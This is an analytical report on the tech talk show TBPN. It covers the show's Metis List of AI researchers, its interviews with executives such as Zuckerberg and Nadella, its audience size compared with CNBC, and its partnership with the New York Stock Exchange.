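Abruscato says nobody had covered AI hiring this way before, though the hosts had already made the same joke about journalists. In an early episode of Technology Brothers, according to TBPN's archive, Coogan announced "breaking news" from "media free agency", a "blockbuster trade" sending the reporter Taylor Lorenz from The Washington Post to The Information. He called her a "huge pickup". The AI hires they covered later would also astonish people outside the industry.

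Abruscato calls the coverage one of the biggest reasons people learned of the show. That is plausible, but he gave no figures from before and after the cards appeared. The show was also booking more prominent guests that summer, so the effect of the cards is hard to separate from that of the interviews.

### The Metis List

On July 29, 2025, TBPN published the Metis List, a ranking of the world's top 100 AI researchers. These details come from TBPN Digest, whose summaries may contain errors, since one wrongly gives Hays's first name as Patrick.

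According to TBPN Digest's *TBPN launches the Metis List, ranking the world's top 100 AI researchers* (2025), the hosts built on a list of researchers already circulating in Silicon Valley. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly used that earlier list for recruiting. According to the same summary, he also used the Metis List itself, but this is much less likely because the list had only come out that day.

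TBPN started with the top 5,000 researchers on Google Scholar. It then narrowed the list with help from contacts at the major AI laboratories, considering each researcher's number of papers, citations and research topics. The hosts also invited experts to rank researchers against each other, roughly as the Elo system rates chess players. Several experts wouldn't let the show name them because they didn't want to be seen picking favorites.

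The list was partly a joke. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer who died in 1954, came sixth. The hosts also planned to use it for future material by making a trading card when someone on the list changed jobs. Visitors to the list's website could leave an email address to hear about later releases.

Two weeks later, TBPN expanded the list to 128 names and changed how it chose them. TBPN Digest's *TBPN Metis List expands to 128 AI researchers* (2025) reports that the hosts thought they had relied too much on citations and on researchers' prominence on Twitter. The leading laboratories had become secretive and published little, so someone doing important work might have few recent papers. The new version gave more weight to insiders' accounts of each person's influence.

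After the change, Noam Shazeer, who works on Google's Gemini models, replaced Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in first place. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had not been ranked before, entered in third. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dropped off the list from the top ten. Turing was gone too, although the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who died in 1716, stayed on as a hidden joke. Critics noticed that Rich Sutton and John Carmack were still missing.

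OpenAI had 24 people on the new list, DeepMind 23 and Anthropic 22, together more than half of it. The three companies may well have employed that share of the best researchers, but TBPN had also asked contacts at the major laboratories for advice, and those contacts would know their own colleagues best. Because the rankings could change so much in two weeks, they were a better guide to researchers' reputations inside the industry than to the quality of their research.

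Some people at AI laboratories did take the list seriously, even though it came from a media company with about ten employees. According to TBPN Digest, a few teams asked to be removed because they feared rivals would try to hire their members. However, the hosts had an interest in telling that story, and the summary doesn't identify the teams.

### The New York Times profile

Mike Isaac profiled the show for The New York Times in *How 'TBPN' Became Silicon Valley's Newest Obsession*, published on October 11, 2025, about a year after the first episode. The subheading teasingly describes a program "on which no career move is too trivial to document". The trading cards had begun with researchers whose pay was national news, but the hosts were also covering people almost unknown outside the industry. Harris later gave the example of the first person accepted into the Neurodivergent Fellowship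 at Palantir, the data-analysis company. TBPN also congratulates technology couples on their engagements.

Coogan recalls that Isaac called the show "SportsCenter for the LinkedIn crowd", a reference to ESPN's daily news and highlights program. The description fits the trading cards, which present the promotions and new jobs that office workers announce on LinkedIn as if they were sports signings.

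Business Insider's *I dove deep into the SportsCenter of Silicon Valley* probably compared the show to sports television before Isaac did, since it describes the show as less than a year old. UnHerd, an online magazine, also traces TBPN's split-screen discussions and canned sound effects to sports shows.

Coogan plays down ESPN's influence. He told Television Academy that he and Hays don't watch much sports coverage or try to copy ESPN's techniques, and that the resemblance is "more spiritual" because they bring energy and lightheartedness to business news. jdahl's account differs slightly, listing SportsCenter's graphics among the things the hosts borrowed. Abruscato is more comfortable with the comparison. He said people doubted in ESPN's early days that nonstop sports would find an audience, and that TBPN faced the same doubt about three hours of technology talk a day.

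The headline was the most useful part of the article for TBPN. The show's podcast descriptions now say that The New York Times described it as "Silicon Valley's newest obsession", and OpenAI used the phrase too. The attribution is accurate, but headlines are meant to attract readers as well as sum up articles. TBPN quoted the flattering phrase and left out the subheading's joke about trivial career moves. Someone who had only seen a clip could take the phrase as a famous newspaper's assurance that the show mattered.

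### Watching the show get made

Working Theorys' essay *The Season Finale of TBPN*, published after the sale, offers another explanation for the attention. Its author, who has been friendly with Coogan, Hays and Abruscato for years, tuned in "more to spectate than to voraciously consume", to see which segments the hosts were testing, which important guests they had persuaded to come on, and what enormous object they had added to the set. The essay describes this "meta-show" as the main show, and says founders and investors wanted to appear in it.

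The author claims this is a general rule for products whose users are mostly influential insiders, and compares TBPN with Clubhouse, an audio app that was briefly very popular in Silicon Valley during the pandemic. People who build companies would naturally enjoy watching two founders build one in public, with a new gong or a bigger studio every few months. Interest in TBPN's methods supports this. The AI-written post about its clips drew more than half as many views as the average clip is supposed to get, and jdahl drew 12 lessons for others from a long interview with the hosts.

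But the essay mainly describes how one well-connected viewer watched the show. Abruscato says the audience wants to hear from experts, and judging by the YouTube figures, episodes with famous guests seem to draw far more viewers than ordinary ones. Someone who sees a minute of Huberman or Kalanick on X doesn't need to know that the hosts once worked in a dark room at a private club. The story of the show's growth probably mattered most to regular viewers, many of whom knew the hosts or hoped to be guests, while the clips reached everyone else.

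## How the show got chief executives on air

Clips of famous guests tended to be the most popular, so the show's growth on X depended partly on whom the team could book. Abruscato told Television Academy that booking the most prominent guests, whom he calls "Tier 1", usually takes a lot of negotiation. He said that when someone is in the day's news and already knows the team, they send that person a direct message with a Zoom link.

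This quick method lets the hosts add a guest at the last moment when news breaks. Black writes that they have even booked well-known people by direct message while on camera. She thinks some of their biggest guests are people hardly anyone outside X would recognize. Her example is Soham Parekh, a software engineer who had been working for several startups at once. People on X spent a day discussing this, so a weekly podcast would have interviewed him after they had lost interest.

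Many guests also approach the show first. Abruscato said founders and public-relations firms offer the team exclusive news dozens of times a day. The team sends them to The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg or the Financial Times, and invites them to discuss the news on the show once it is out.

The hosts share the booking with Abruscato and Shawa, but their own contacts gave them a head start. Black says they text with half of Silicon Valley and casually mention Christmas parties at Peter Thiel's. Some of their best-known guests already had connections to them. Sam Altman had backed Soylent, Coogan had made videos about Alex Karp's company, Palantir, and Dylan Field, who runs Figma, was a friend. These connections don't prove that any of the three came as a favor, but most new podcasts would have had to contact a press office first.

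### Figma, Andreessen and OpenAI

On July 31, 2025, Coogan and Hays broadcast from the New York Stock Exchange as Figma went public. Trading opened while they were on the air, and Hays had to stop talking because he couldn't hear himself over the cheering. The shares, priced at $33 the evening before, reached $107 within minutes of the opening, according to *Figma shares more than triple in soaring public debut* (Garfinkle, 2025).

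TBPN's episode page lists six guests: Field and Figma's chief technology officer, partners from three venture firms that had invested in the company, and Lynn Martin, the president of the exchange. Coogan told Black that Martin had stopped by off the air to say she was a fan, but she also appeared on the show as its last guest. Booking them separately might have taken weeks, but that day they were all in the same building and in an excellent mood. Coogan laughed afterward that guests who had just become much richer held their own microphones and rang the gong "like kids".

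All six guests had helped build, finance or list Figma, so none was likely to say that $107 was too much. Figma also advertised on TBPN, as the hosts said when they thanked their sponsors at the start.

The hosts also made new contacts on the trip. That night they gave a party with the newsletter writer Emily Sundberg at a private club. Black saw Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC and The New York Times there, along with Joe Weisenthal, co-host of the podcast Odd Lots.

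Marc Andreessen came on the show the following Wednesday, August 6. According to TBPN's newsletter the next morning, *We're Interviewing OpenAI Leadership All Day* (2025), he talked about Apple's absence from the AI race and said he used GPT to write himself 30-page "novels" on subjects he wanted to understand. The chief executive of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, was on the same episode.

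OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and five of its leaders came on the show that day: Mark Chen, the chief research officer; Greg Brockman, the president; Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer; Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer; and Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research. Altman wasn't among them. He had presented the model at 10 a.m., an hour before TBPN usually starts.

That morning's newsletter listed 12 guests. All of them appeared, and TBPN's episode page lists three more, all from companies that make AI tools. Those three were probably quick bookings of the kind Abruscato described. The OpenAI interviews must have taken more planning, because the newsletter gave an exact time for each executive. Chen and Brockman both started within a few minutes of their scheduled times.

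Black, who has covered technology for years, writes that reporters spend years begging for exclusive interviews like these. In them, Brockman recalled that in 2022 OpenAI had to pay contractors to use GPT's precursors, according to TBPN's *The Implications of GPT-5*. Friar said ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

Viewers also heard about GPT-5's weaknesses. Before the first interview, a colleague of the hosts reported that the model had scored 9.9 percent on the second version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, against 16 percent for Elon Musk's Grok 4. Later, Claire Vo, founder of the software company ChatPRD, complained that GPT-5 was too wordy.

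### Mark Zuckerberg at Meta Connect

Zuckerberg was the first chief executive from the Magnificent Seven (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) to appear on the show. TBPN's *LIVE from Meta* (2025) dates the episode to September 17, 2025, the day Meta introduced glasses with a built-in display at Connect, its annual conference. The hosts broadcast from Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park.

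Meta had been getting to know the hosts. Hays said on the air that the company had given them three significant demonstrations of its devices, the first a few months earlier. TBPN's page for the episode lists 13 guests, nine of them Meta employees, including the heads of Instagram and Threads. Zuckerberg's part took less than 12 minutes of a show that lasted more than three hours. That suits a communications department, because one short appearance by the chief executive came with an afternoon of attention for his staff and products.

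Coogan first asked Zuckerberg whether he was still winded from a run. He and Hays then asked what developers would be able to do with the glasses and how Meta had seen early on that glasses and AI belonged together. They also asked what "personal superintelligence" would mean in practice. Coogan asked whether he could one day photograph Zuckerberg's watch and have AI order one for his business partner, how brands would change, and how many pairs of glasses people would own. At the end, Zuckerberg hit a gong and signed it, and the hosts promised to retire the gong like a player's jersey.

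Zuckerberg made little news. His most interesting answer was about the wristband that controls the glasses by sensing the wearer's muscle signals. He said it might become a separate product, perhaps for use while watching television. He also compared augmented reality to the phone and virtual reality to the TV, and predicted that people would want both.

The hosts didn't ask him about the cost of Meta's AI plans, child safety, privacy, or his hiring campaign. The hiring omission is surprising because they had spent the summer making trading cards about the campaign. Earlier in the show, Alexandr Wang, who ran Meta's new AI laboratory, had talked about building the team.

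The hosts should also have asked about privacy. Zuckerberg said the AI in the glasses would eventually run all the time and follow the wearer's conversations. Hays responded by suggesting that it could supply a word the wearer had forgotten, and neither host asked what the other person in the conversation might think. Less than three hours earlier, Coogan and Hays had discussed another company's camera glasses, which had annoyed people because the wearer could switch off the recording light.

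Zuckerberg gave other interviews around the same event. A university archive of his public statements includes two that it dates to September 18: Zuckerberg and Heath (2025), *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*, a conversation with the technology journalist Alex Heath, and Zuckerberg and Cheung (2025), *Mark Zuckerberg on AI Glasses, Superintelligence, Neural Control, and More*. Heath's newsletter, Sources, presented his interview as being about the AI bubble, which TBPN did not discuss.

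The interview still mattered a great deal to the show. Inabinet's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that calls the interview a "breakout" and says the show's popularity surged afterward. The New York Times profile came out less than four weeks later and probably contributed to the surge.

### Satya Nadella and the OpenAI deal

The hosts opened their show on October 28, 2025, by saying they were on a "quest" to interview the chief executives of the Magnificent Seven. They were in San Francisco for GitHub Universe, GitHub's annual conference, and their first guest was Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft.

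The timing was good because Microsoft and OpenAI had announced new terms for their partnership that day. OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can still sell shares. Microsoft would own about 27 percent of the new corporation, worth $135 billion. Coogan and Hays spent much of the first 18 minutes reading out the terms and working out their meaning, which left them well prepared.

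According to the transcript on TBPN's page for the episode, Coogan first asked Nadella to explain, as if to a five-year-old, what had changed. Nadella instead talked about how the partnership had begun, and nobody went back to the question. Coogan followed up by asking whether $1 billion had felt like a big check in 2019, given that Microsoft now takes in about that much every business day.

Most of the news came from the history. Nadella said he thought Musk had sent the email asking for credits on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when OpenAI was starting out. He also recalled Bill Gates telling him that he would "burn this billion dollars". Hays then asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the new agreement called for a panel of experts to confirm any announcement that OpenAI had achieved it. Nadella joked that he would put the hosts on the panel, then said AGI had become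 "a bit of a nonsensical word" and that he thought Altman agreed.

Over about half an hour, the hosts also asked about energy, video games, Microsoft's own AI models and whether Nadella cared more about returns than his competitors did. Coogan relayed a question from Eric Glyman, the chief executive of Ramp, who asked how to run a company of more than a thousand people when AI might soon change how many it needed. Coogan mentioned that Ramp "makes the show possible".

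The hosts left out two of the most important terms. OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Hays had read out both before the interview, and had also wondered how many of the open points the companies would need to settle before OpenAI could go public. Any of these would have made a good question for Nadella, who was probably better placed to answer than anyone except Altman.

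Other publications picked up the story about Gates, though not always accurately. Windows Central reported that Nadella had initially found it challenging to get the board's approval, but in the full interview he said that he needed the approval and that it was "not that hard" to convince anyone. Fortune was still covering the Gates remark in February, almost four months later (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

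TBPN's transcript of that day's Diet TBPN, the show's short version, doesn't include the Musk email, the Gates remark, or the line about AGI being nonsensical. The staff did keep Glyman's question. They seem to have chosen passages that explained Nadella's thinking, while reporters wanted the anecdotes.

Two weeks later, Nadella gave a longer interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Harvey (2025) calls it rare and expansive in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*. TBPN's advantage was that it had Nadella on the show on the day of the deal.

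### Why guests said yes

Guests didn't have to explain the basics. Coogan told Television Academy that he listens to other interviews his guests have given, and that the hosts have often been discussing a company for months before anyone from it comes on. He thinks their hardest questions are about technical decisions and whether a strategy makes sense. In the Nadella interview, for example, the hosts knew the terms of the deal and the history behind it. An executive who enjoys talking about the business would much prefer that kind of conversation to explaining what the company's products are.

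The hosts were also reliably warm. They congratulated both Zuckerberg and Nadella, gave them a gong to hit and asked them to sign it, and didn't try to catch them out. A chief executive with a product to launch has an obvious reason to choose such a friendly interview, whether or not it serves the public.

Guests could share their interviews afterward. Nadella posted about his, calling it a "super fun conversation" and thanking the hosts for bringing the show to GitHub Universe.

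The audience was small but unusually useful to people raising money or hiring. Hays told Black that fans such as the investor Joshua Kushner and Larry Ellison of Oracle can be worth more as viewers than as guests. A founder with ten minutes on the show might reach someone who could finance the next round. Large companies competing for AI researchers had a similar reason to appear. At Connect, Wang talked about Meta's resources and the density of talent in his lab, the same things he would tell a researcher he wanted to hire.

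The show gave some guests a friendly reception when they faced public criticism. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, false rumors spread that Augustus Doricko was to blame. His company, Rainmaker, seeds clouds to make rain. The hosts, who were friends of Doricko, had him on the show. Black says the show can give friends in this position a "soft landing".

She also calls an appearance a status marker for the technology elite, which helps explain why each famous guest made the next one easier to get. A cautious press office could watch the Zuckerberg interview and see that nothing had gone wrong. The show's standard description soon named Zuckerberg, Altman, Mark Cuban and Nadella, so anyone invited knew who else had appeared. Relationships with companies also carried over from one booking to the next. The head of GitHub had been on the show in August, less than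 three months before the hosts met Nadella at GitHub's conference. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't establish how much each booking depended on the one before. The hosts were also becoming better known for other reasons, including the trading cards.

### How far the guest list went

By June 2026, Zuckerberg and Nadella were still the only Magnificent Seven chief executives who had come on the show. The team had gone seven months without adding a third, although Abruscato said that getting all seven was a personal and professional goal. Other well-known guests had appeared in the meantime, including Travis Kalanick in March. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, had still not come on, even though Google's Gemini was already a sponsor on the day of the Nadella interview.

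Some independent creators had interviewed more than two of these chief executives. Just before Zuckerberg came on at Connect, Hays asked another guest, Tiffany Janzen, who makes technology videos with a team of about five, how to get such interviews. She said she had already interviewed Zuckerberg, Nadella and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and advised the hosts to be themselves and know what the executives were building. Meta and Microsoft were clearly willing to talk to creators they liked, and TBPN wasn't the first.

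Most guests were much less famous. Even on the day GPT-5 launched, six people from startups were scheduled between 1:00 and 2:00, one every ten minutes. The day before, Andreessen had shared the show with the heads of Lovable, which makes an AI coding tool, and Rillet, an accounting-software startup. These guests filled the hours between the big names, and they could usually come at short notice.

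They also account for most of the show's interviews. Abruscato told Television Academy that the team had done "thousands of interviews" in a year and a half. The total is very likely more than 1,000. The show would have made about 250 weekday broadcasts between June 2025 and June 2026, so it would have needed an average of four guests per broadcast to reach 1,000, and the ordinary episodes with known guest lists had seven or nine. At seven per broadcast, the total would be about 1,750, so "thousands" is a slight exaggeration unless the busiest days were typical. A podcast directory's page for Coogan and Hays shows 385 episodes by March 2026, but that number includes the short Diet TBPN versions, so it can't confirm the interview total.

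The number of different people is lower because many guests come back. Field has been on at least twice, Andrew Reed of Sequoia had been a guest before the Figma broadcast, and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk is a regular. More than 1,000 individual guests is still plausible, but only if most came once.

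## How many people watched, and whether TBPN competed with CNBC

TBPN's audience was much smaller than one might expect from its guest list. In May 2025 the show had about 7,000 subscribers on YouTube and, counting the hosts' personal accounts, roughly 130,000 followers on X, according to TBPN Digest's summary of The Information's profile *How the ‘Technology Brothers’ Seized Silicon Valley*. Abram Brown, who wrote the profile, called the numbers "incredibly niche", and the hosts largely agreed.

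By the following March, the show had 56,000 YouTube subscribers, eight times as many. The Ankler reported that month that it averaged about 50,000 live unique viewers, a count of the different people or accounts that watched any part of an episode. On April 2, 2026, the day of the sale to OpenAI, a news report in Daily AI News' *OpenAI just bought TBPN* put the average at about 70,000 viewers. Abruscato gave Television Academy the same number of unique viewers in June, beginning his answer with "Last we checked".

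The audience probably didn't grow by 40 percent in the roughly two weeks between the first two reports. The Ankler counted live viewers, while the later figure may include people who played the episode afterward. Abruscato also didn't explain how the team recognizes someone who watches on both X and YouTube. If it adds the platforms' totals together, it counts that person twice.

Outsiders found lower numbers. The week after the sale, Ryan Broderick checked the show's public view counts for Garbage Day, his newsletter about internet culture. In *The Show For Big Tech Sellouts Sold Out To Big Tech*, he reported that TBPN's livestreams usually got between 4,000 and 7,000 views on YouTube, and that one on X from just before the sale had about 14,000. Later in April, a Marketing School host opened TBPN's X page about two hours after a broadcast and read out a count of 5,000.

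Broderick's counts come to about 20,000 views per episode. To reach The Ankler's figure of 50,000 live viewers, the show would need about 30,000 more on LinkedIn, where it also streams, unless Broderick looked at unusually quiet days or the platforms count live viewers separately. He was not a neutral judge, since he joked that advertisers should notice his newsletter had an audience of about the same size. Still, outsiders could check his counts but not the company's.

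Broderick's counts may also explain Ed Elson's figure of 7,000 views for an average episode, which he gave when comparing the show with its clips. That figure is at the top of Broderick's range for YouTube, so it may leave out views on X.

*TBPN* (2026), in Fast Company's spring issue, gives the highest figure, more than 130,000 simultaneous livestream viewers on good days. An episode with that many simultaneous viewers must have at least as many unique viewers, which would be nearly twice the average. A famous guest could draw that audience, but it is more likely that someone confused total views with simultaneous viewers.

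| Date | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 7,000 YouTube subscribers; about 130,000 X followers, including the hosts' own accounts | The Information, as summarized by TBPN Digest |
| March 2026 | 56,000 YouTube subscribers; about 50,000 live unique viewers an episode | The Ankler |
| Spring 2026 | More than 130,000 simultaneous viewers on good days | Fast Company |
| April 2, 2026 | About 70,000 viewers an episode | Daily AI News, copying a news report |
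| The week after the sale | Under 60,000 YouTube subscribers; about 330,000 X followers; 4,000 to 7,000 views per YouTube livestream | Garbage Day |
| April 8, 2026 | 74,000 YouTube subscribers; about 345,000 X followers | Michigan Public |
| June 2026 | About 70,000 unique viewers an episode | Abruscato, in Television Academy |

### Unique viewers and average audience

Television networks usually measure the average audience instead, which is the number of people watching at a typical moment. Someone who watches for two minutes adds as much to a count of unique viewers as someone who watches for three hours, but far less to an average audience.

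A show's average audience is the number of unique viewers multiplied by the average minutes each one watches, divided by the length of the program in minutes. If 50,000 people each watch 20 minutes of a 180-minute show, the average audience is about 5,600. With 70,000 people, it is about 7,800. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and TBPN doesn't seem to have published the real number. If each of the 70,000 stayed for an hour, the average audience would be about 23,000.

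CNBC averaged 190,000 viewers during the business day, from 9:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. in New York, and 112,000 in the evening, its lowest evening average since 1992. Fox Business, its main rival, averaged 226,000 during the business day. These Nielsen ratings come from a Fox News Media press release, *Fox Business Network Closes 2025 Leading CNBC in Viewers Across the Board* (2026).

TBPN airs from 2 to 5 p.m. Eastern time, so it competes directly with CNBC's afternoon programs. According to the press release, Fox's 4 p.m. show had 288,000 viewers, 70 percent more than CNBC's Closing Bell, which means Closing Bell had about 170,000. Even if all 70,000 of TBPN's unique viewers had watched every minute, its average audience would have been well under half of Closing Bell's. If they had watched for 20 minutes each, it would have been less than a twentieth.

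Comparing TBPN's 70,000 with CNBC's 190,000 therefore makes the two look much closer than they were. If CNBC's viewers also stayed for 20 minutes each, about 4.3 million different people would have to watch during the business day to produce its average of 190,000. Versant's *CNBC and New York Stock Exchange Extend Longstanding Partnership* (2026), a press release from the network's owner, says CNBC reaches half a billion people a month across all platforms.

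The gap is narrower among younger adults. Only 41,000 of CNBC's 190,000 business-day viewers were between 25 and 54, the group that many television advertisers pay most to reach. Fox promotes its total audience, which was larger than CNBC's, but it had just 12,000 viewers of that age. To match CNBC's 41,000, TBPN's 70,000 viewers would all have to be in the age group and each watch for an hour and three quarters. That would still be difficult for a ten-person show, but TBPN would need a much smaller increase to catch CNBC in this age group than in total viewers.

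CNBC is itself small for a news channel. Versant's *MS NOW Ends 2025 with Twice as Many Primetime Viewers* (2025) reports nearly 600,000 average-minute viewers across the day for MS NOW, the political channel formerly called MSNBC. CNBC averaged 120,000 across the day. Business television has long made money from a small audience that advertisers particularly want, and TBPN was trying to do the same with an even smaller one.

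A proper comparison with CNBC would require a count of TBPN's simultaneous viewers, and no reliable independent count seems to exist. The public view counts are consistent with a small average audience. If each of the roughly 20,000 views Broderick found had lasted one hour of the three-hour show, about 7,000 people would have been watching at a typical moment. The true figure was probably below 10,000 on an ordinary day.

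### The 200,000 people the hosts wanted

Coogan didn't want a mass audience. "If TBPN hits 10M subscribers, something has gone very wrong," he wrote on LinkedIn in March 2026, in a post that Broderick quotes. He added that he and Hays had known from the beginning that their core audience was about 200,000 people.

A founder with a small audience has an obvious reason to say he meant to stay small. The claim is easier to believe here because Coogan had already shown that he could reach millions, with two YouTube videos that had 3 million and 8 million views, and because he and Hays left out politics, which would have brought in more people.

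Not all of the show's 70,000 unique viewers belonged to its intended audience of 200,000 people. At least 145,000 of its 345,000 followers on X were outside that group, and many viewers were probably students, job seekers and ordinary employees who wanted to follow the industry. If every viewer had belonged to the intended audience, the show would have reached about a third of it, an extraordinary share for any program.

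Abruscato also described the viewers more modestly than some others have. The Television Academy wrote in its introduction that they include "upper-echelon opinion shapers and decision makers". Asked who a typical viewer was, Abruscato mentioned the next generation of founders, people working at young companies, and investors. Young first-time founders could be very valuable to a sponsor that sells accounting software, but they are a different audience from the chief executives who came on as guests.

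There is good evidence that some powerful people watched. Sam Altman called TBPN his "favorite tech show", according to Michigan Public, although he was explaining why his company had bought it. Fidji Simo, the executive who announced the purchase to OpenAI's staff, told them that "a lot of you already watch it". She also had a reason to praise the show, but the employees would have known if her claim was false. Hays had named Joshua Kushner and Larry Ellison as fans.

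Messages sent during the broadcast are better evidence because the senders weren't trying to sell a company or defend buying one. The messages show that people were paying attention, but the few senders known by name, such as Eric Glyman of Ramp, tend to be friends, guests or sponsors.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Bought a Livestream No One Watches*, a blog post commenting on Broderick's article, doubts that many founders and executives can watch a three-hour livestream every day. That is surely right, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that they watch some of it, because ten minutes on a phone is enough to count as a unique viewer. The Ankler says billionaires, investors and founders obsessively share and discuss the clips, which would let them keep up with TBPN without opening the livestream.

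TBPN lacked an audience survey. Television networks can tell advertisers the age and income of their viewers. Fox, for instance, said in a press release that viewers aged 25 to 54 of five of its programs had a typical income of at least $141,937. TBPN had the names of some impressive viewers and its president's description of the rest. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the audience by job, so the claim that the show reached the right 200,000 people is plausible but untested.

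### Where the two competed

Brown's profile, as TBPN Digest summarizes it, says the hosts wore suits partly so that a public company's cautious press office would see the show as being as safe as Bloomberg or CNBC. Abruscato called the show a "next-generation CNBC". Black compared it to CNBC more loosely, describing it as "part CNBC Squawk Box, part Joe Rogan, part Daily Show" in a passage that Roush (2026) reprints in *The cult-like tech podcast that breaks news*.

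According to Fast Company, CNBC's producers plan their programs by looking at the public markets, while Coogan and Hays look at what is trending on X. Hays says they cover 50 to 100 topics in a broadcast. On most days, a viewer would have been better off with CNBC for an explanation of a fall in the market, but would have preferred TBPN for an explanation of an argument about a startup.

TBPN and CNBC competed most directly for guests. Travis Kalanick chose to announce Atoms on TBPN, and CNBC covered the interview afterward. For a founder making an announcement, an hour with two friendly hosts was more useful than a few minutes with a larger audience that might not care. But a company reporting its quarterly profits still needed to reach ordinary investors, and most of the Magnificent Seven chief executives had not yet appeared on TBPN.

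Whether TBPN competed with CNBC for advertisers is harder to judge. TBPN's show notes list sponsors such as Cisco, CrowdStrike, MongoDB and Shopify, which mostly sell technology to other businesses and could spend the same money on technology newsletters or podcasts. Another sponsor, the investing app Public, would suit CNBC's viewers at least as well. Sponsors paid to reach the kind of people who watched TBPN, so they would not have expected a television-sized audience. There is little sign that CNBC lost much business to the show.

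Abruscato's account suggests that TBPN had yet to become a serious rival to CNBC. He told Television Academy that the team wanted to make its own version of DealBook, the business newsletter and conference that Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC founded at The New York Times. It also wanted to go to the annual meetings in Davos and at the Milken Institute, tour colleges and "properly take on" the established financial networks. He said that ten people without outside investors could not afford all that. CNBC could routinely send reporters to such events.

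Jim Cramer, the host of CNBC's Mad Money, was a guest on TBPN for about 40 minutes during a broadcast from the New York Stock Exchange, according to the show's episode list. Fox's press release implies that Mad Money averaged about 122,000 viewers, so Cramer already had a much larger audience every evening. He presumably wanted to reach people who didn't watch him on television. CNBC would probably have been more reluctant to let him appear if it had considered TBPN a serious threat.

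### A New York home at the stock exchange

TBPN came closest to CNBC's territory on December 4, 2025, when it announced a partnership with the New York Stock Exchange. The hosts had already broadcast from the building when Figma went public in July. The agreement made the exchange the show's East Coast base, where it would cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. Lynn Martin, the exchange's president, called the show "a really bright spot for 2025", according to TBPN Digest's *TBPN announces exclusive exchange partnership with the New York Stock Exchange* (2025).

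The New York Stock Exchange mentioned the agreement in its market update the next day. Its *NYSE Content Advisory* (2025) calls the exchange TBPN's "New York home" and says the partnership gives the show access to high-profile guests and events, but doesn't give a price. TBPN's show notes also list the exchange among the companies that make the show possible, so it was a sponsor as well as a host.

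Briefly's *Inside the NYSE's surprising partnership with TBPN*, which quotes a Fast Company article, says the show would continue to broadcast from Los Angeles. For TBPN, the main benefit was having somewhere to go on days when a large technology company started trading. The guests would already be in the building, as they had been for Figma, and Coogan and Hays wouldn't have to negotiate for space each time.

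The exchange competes with Nasdaq for technology companies that are about to go public, and some of TBPN's viewers were founders who would one day have to choose between the two. It wanted to become familiar to them years earlier through a show they liked.

The exchange had made a similar bargain with CNBC, which began reporting from the trading floor in 1995. The network got live pictures of the market at work, and its broadcasts put the exchange on television every trading day. TBPN's arrangement three decades later was more limited, because the show would visit the floor rather than work there every day.

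TBPN's deal with the New York Stock Exchange was "exclusive" only in that the show could have no other exchange partner, which kept it from making the same deal with Nasdaq. The exchange could still work with other programs, and it worked with many. It had launched its own weekday morning show in 2024. Cheddar's *Taking Stock to premiere August 18th from NYSE trading floor* (2025) announced another daily program four months before the TBPN deal. BNN Bloomberg (2026) says its show Ticker Take became a partner around the same time as TBPN, and that the exchange designed its studios for established outlets and independent creators to share.

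CNBC kept its place at the exchange after TBPN won one, and renewed its own partnership on July 22, 2026. According to Versant's announcement, CNBC would continue its live coverage from the floor, and CNBC and the exchange would hold more events together.

### Other live shows

TBPN may have influenced other media companies more than it affected CNBC's ratings. The Ankler says that new programs were being built "in TBPN's mold". Its examples are The Breaking & Entering Show, about marketing, which first streamed live on March 4, 2026, and a Hollywood news program from Warner Bailey, who runs the Instagram account Assistants vs. Agents.

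FutureParty's *Livestreaming Starts A New Era Of Talk Shows* groups TBPN with shows about trucking and car dealerships, which suggests a wider move toward live programs for particular trades. The similarity between these shows and TBPN doesn't establish that they copied it.

It is unclear whether TBPN influenced The Information's decision to start a live show. On July 14, 2025, less than two months after Brown's profile, The Information launched TITV, a daily live show about technology and business that streamed on X and YouTube and supplied clips for social media. Jessica Lessin, who runs the company, said subscribers had long asked for video and for a closer look at the newsroom, according to Axios' *The Information launches new video product called TITV* (2025). The article doesn't mention TBPN, but Lessin's staff had certainly studied the show and may have concluded that a live program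 could work.

Unlike TBPN, TITV had a newsroom. Its host was a reporter, and its guests included colleagues who had broken the day's stories. By September 2026, TITV had done more than 1,000 interviews, and The Information had gained more than 1.2 million social media followers since the show's launch, according to Axios' *The Information bets bigger on video with new AI show* (2026). Most of TITV's viewing also came from clips.

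In April 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI bought TBPN, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch MTS (Monitoring the Situation), a livestream on X that was supposed to run 24 hours a day. Marc Andreessen, who had been a guest on TBPN, described it as a tool for "sense-making". Axios' *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* (2026) reports that skeptics pictured venture capitalists switching between browser tabs. Like TBPN, MTS relied on X, but a single venture firm backed it, an arrangement Hays had said would make a media product dull.

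By October 2026, other founders were routinely promoting new business shows by comparing them to CNBC. That month, Sammi Cohen announced Social Commerce Network, a live business program airing three days a week, as "CNBC for the generation that gets their news on their phone", according to *Cohen launching "CNBC for the generation that gets news on their phone"* (Roush, 2026).

CNBC also lost a presenter to the format when Deirdre Bosa, a longtime anchor who covered technology, left in August 2026 to start a daily live show. It began on Yahoo Finance on November 9, with interviews about AI from a studio in San Francisco, as Roush (2026) reports in *Bosa’s new show on AI premieres today*. The show starts at 4 p.m. in New York, when TBPN is beginning its last hour.

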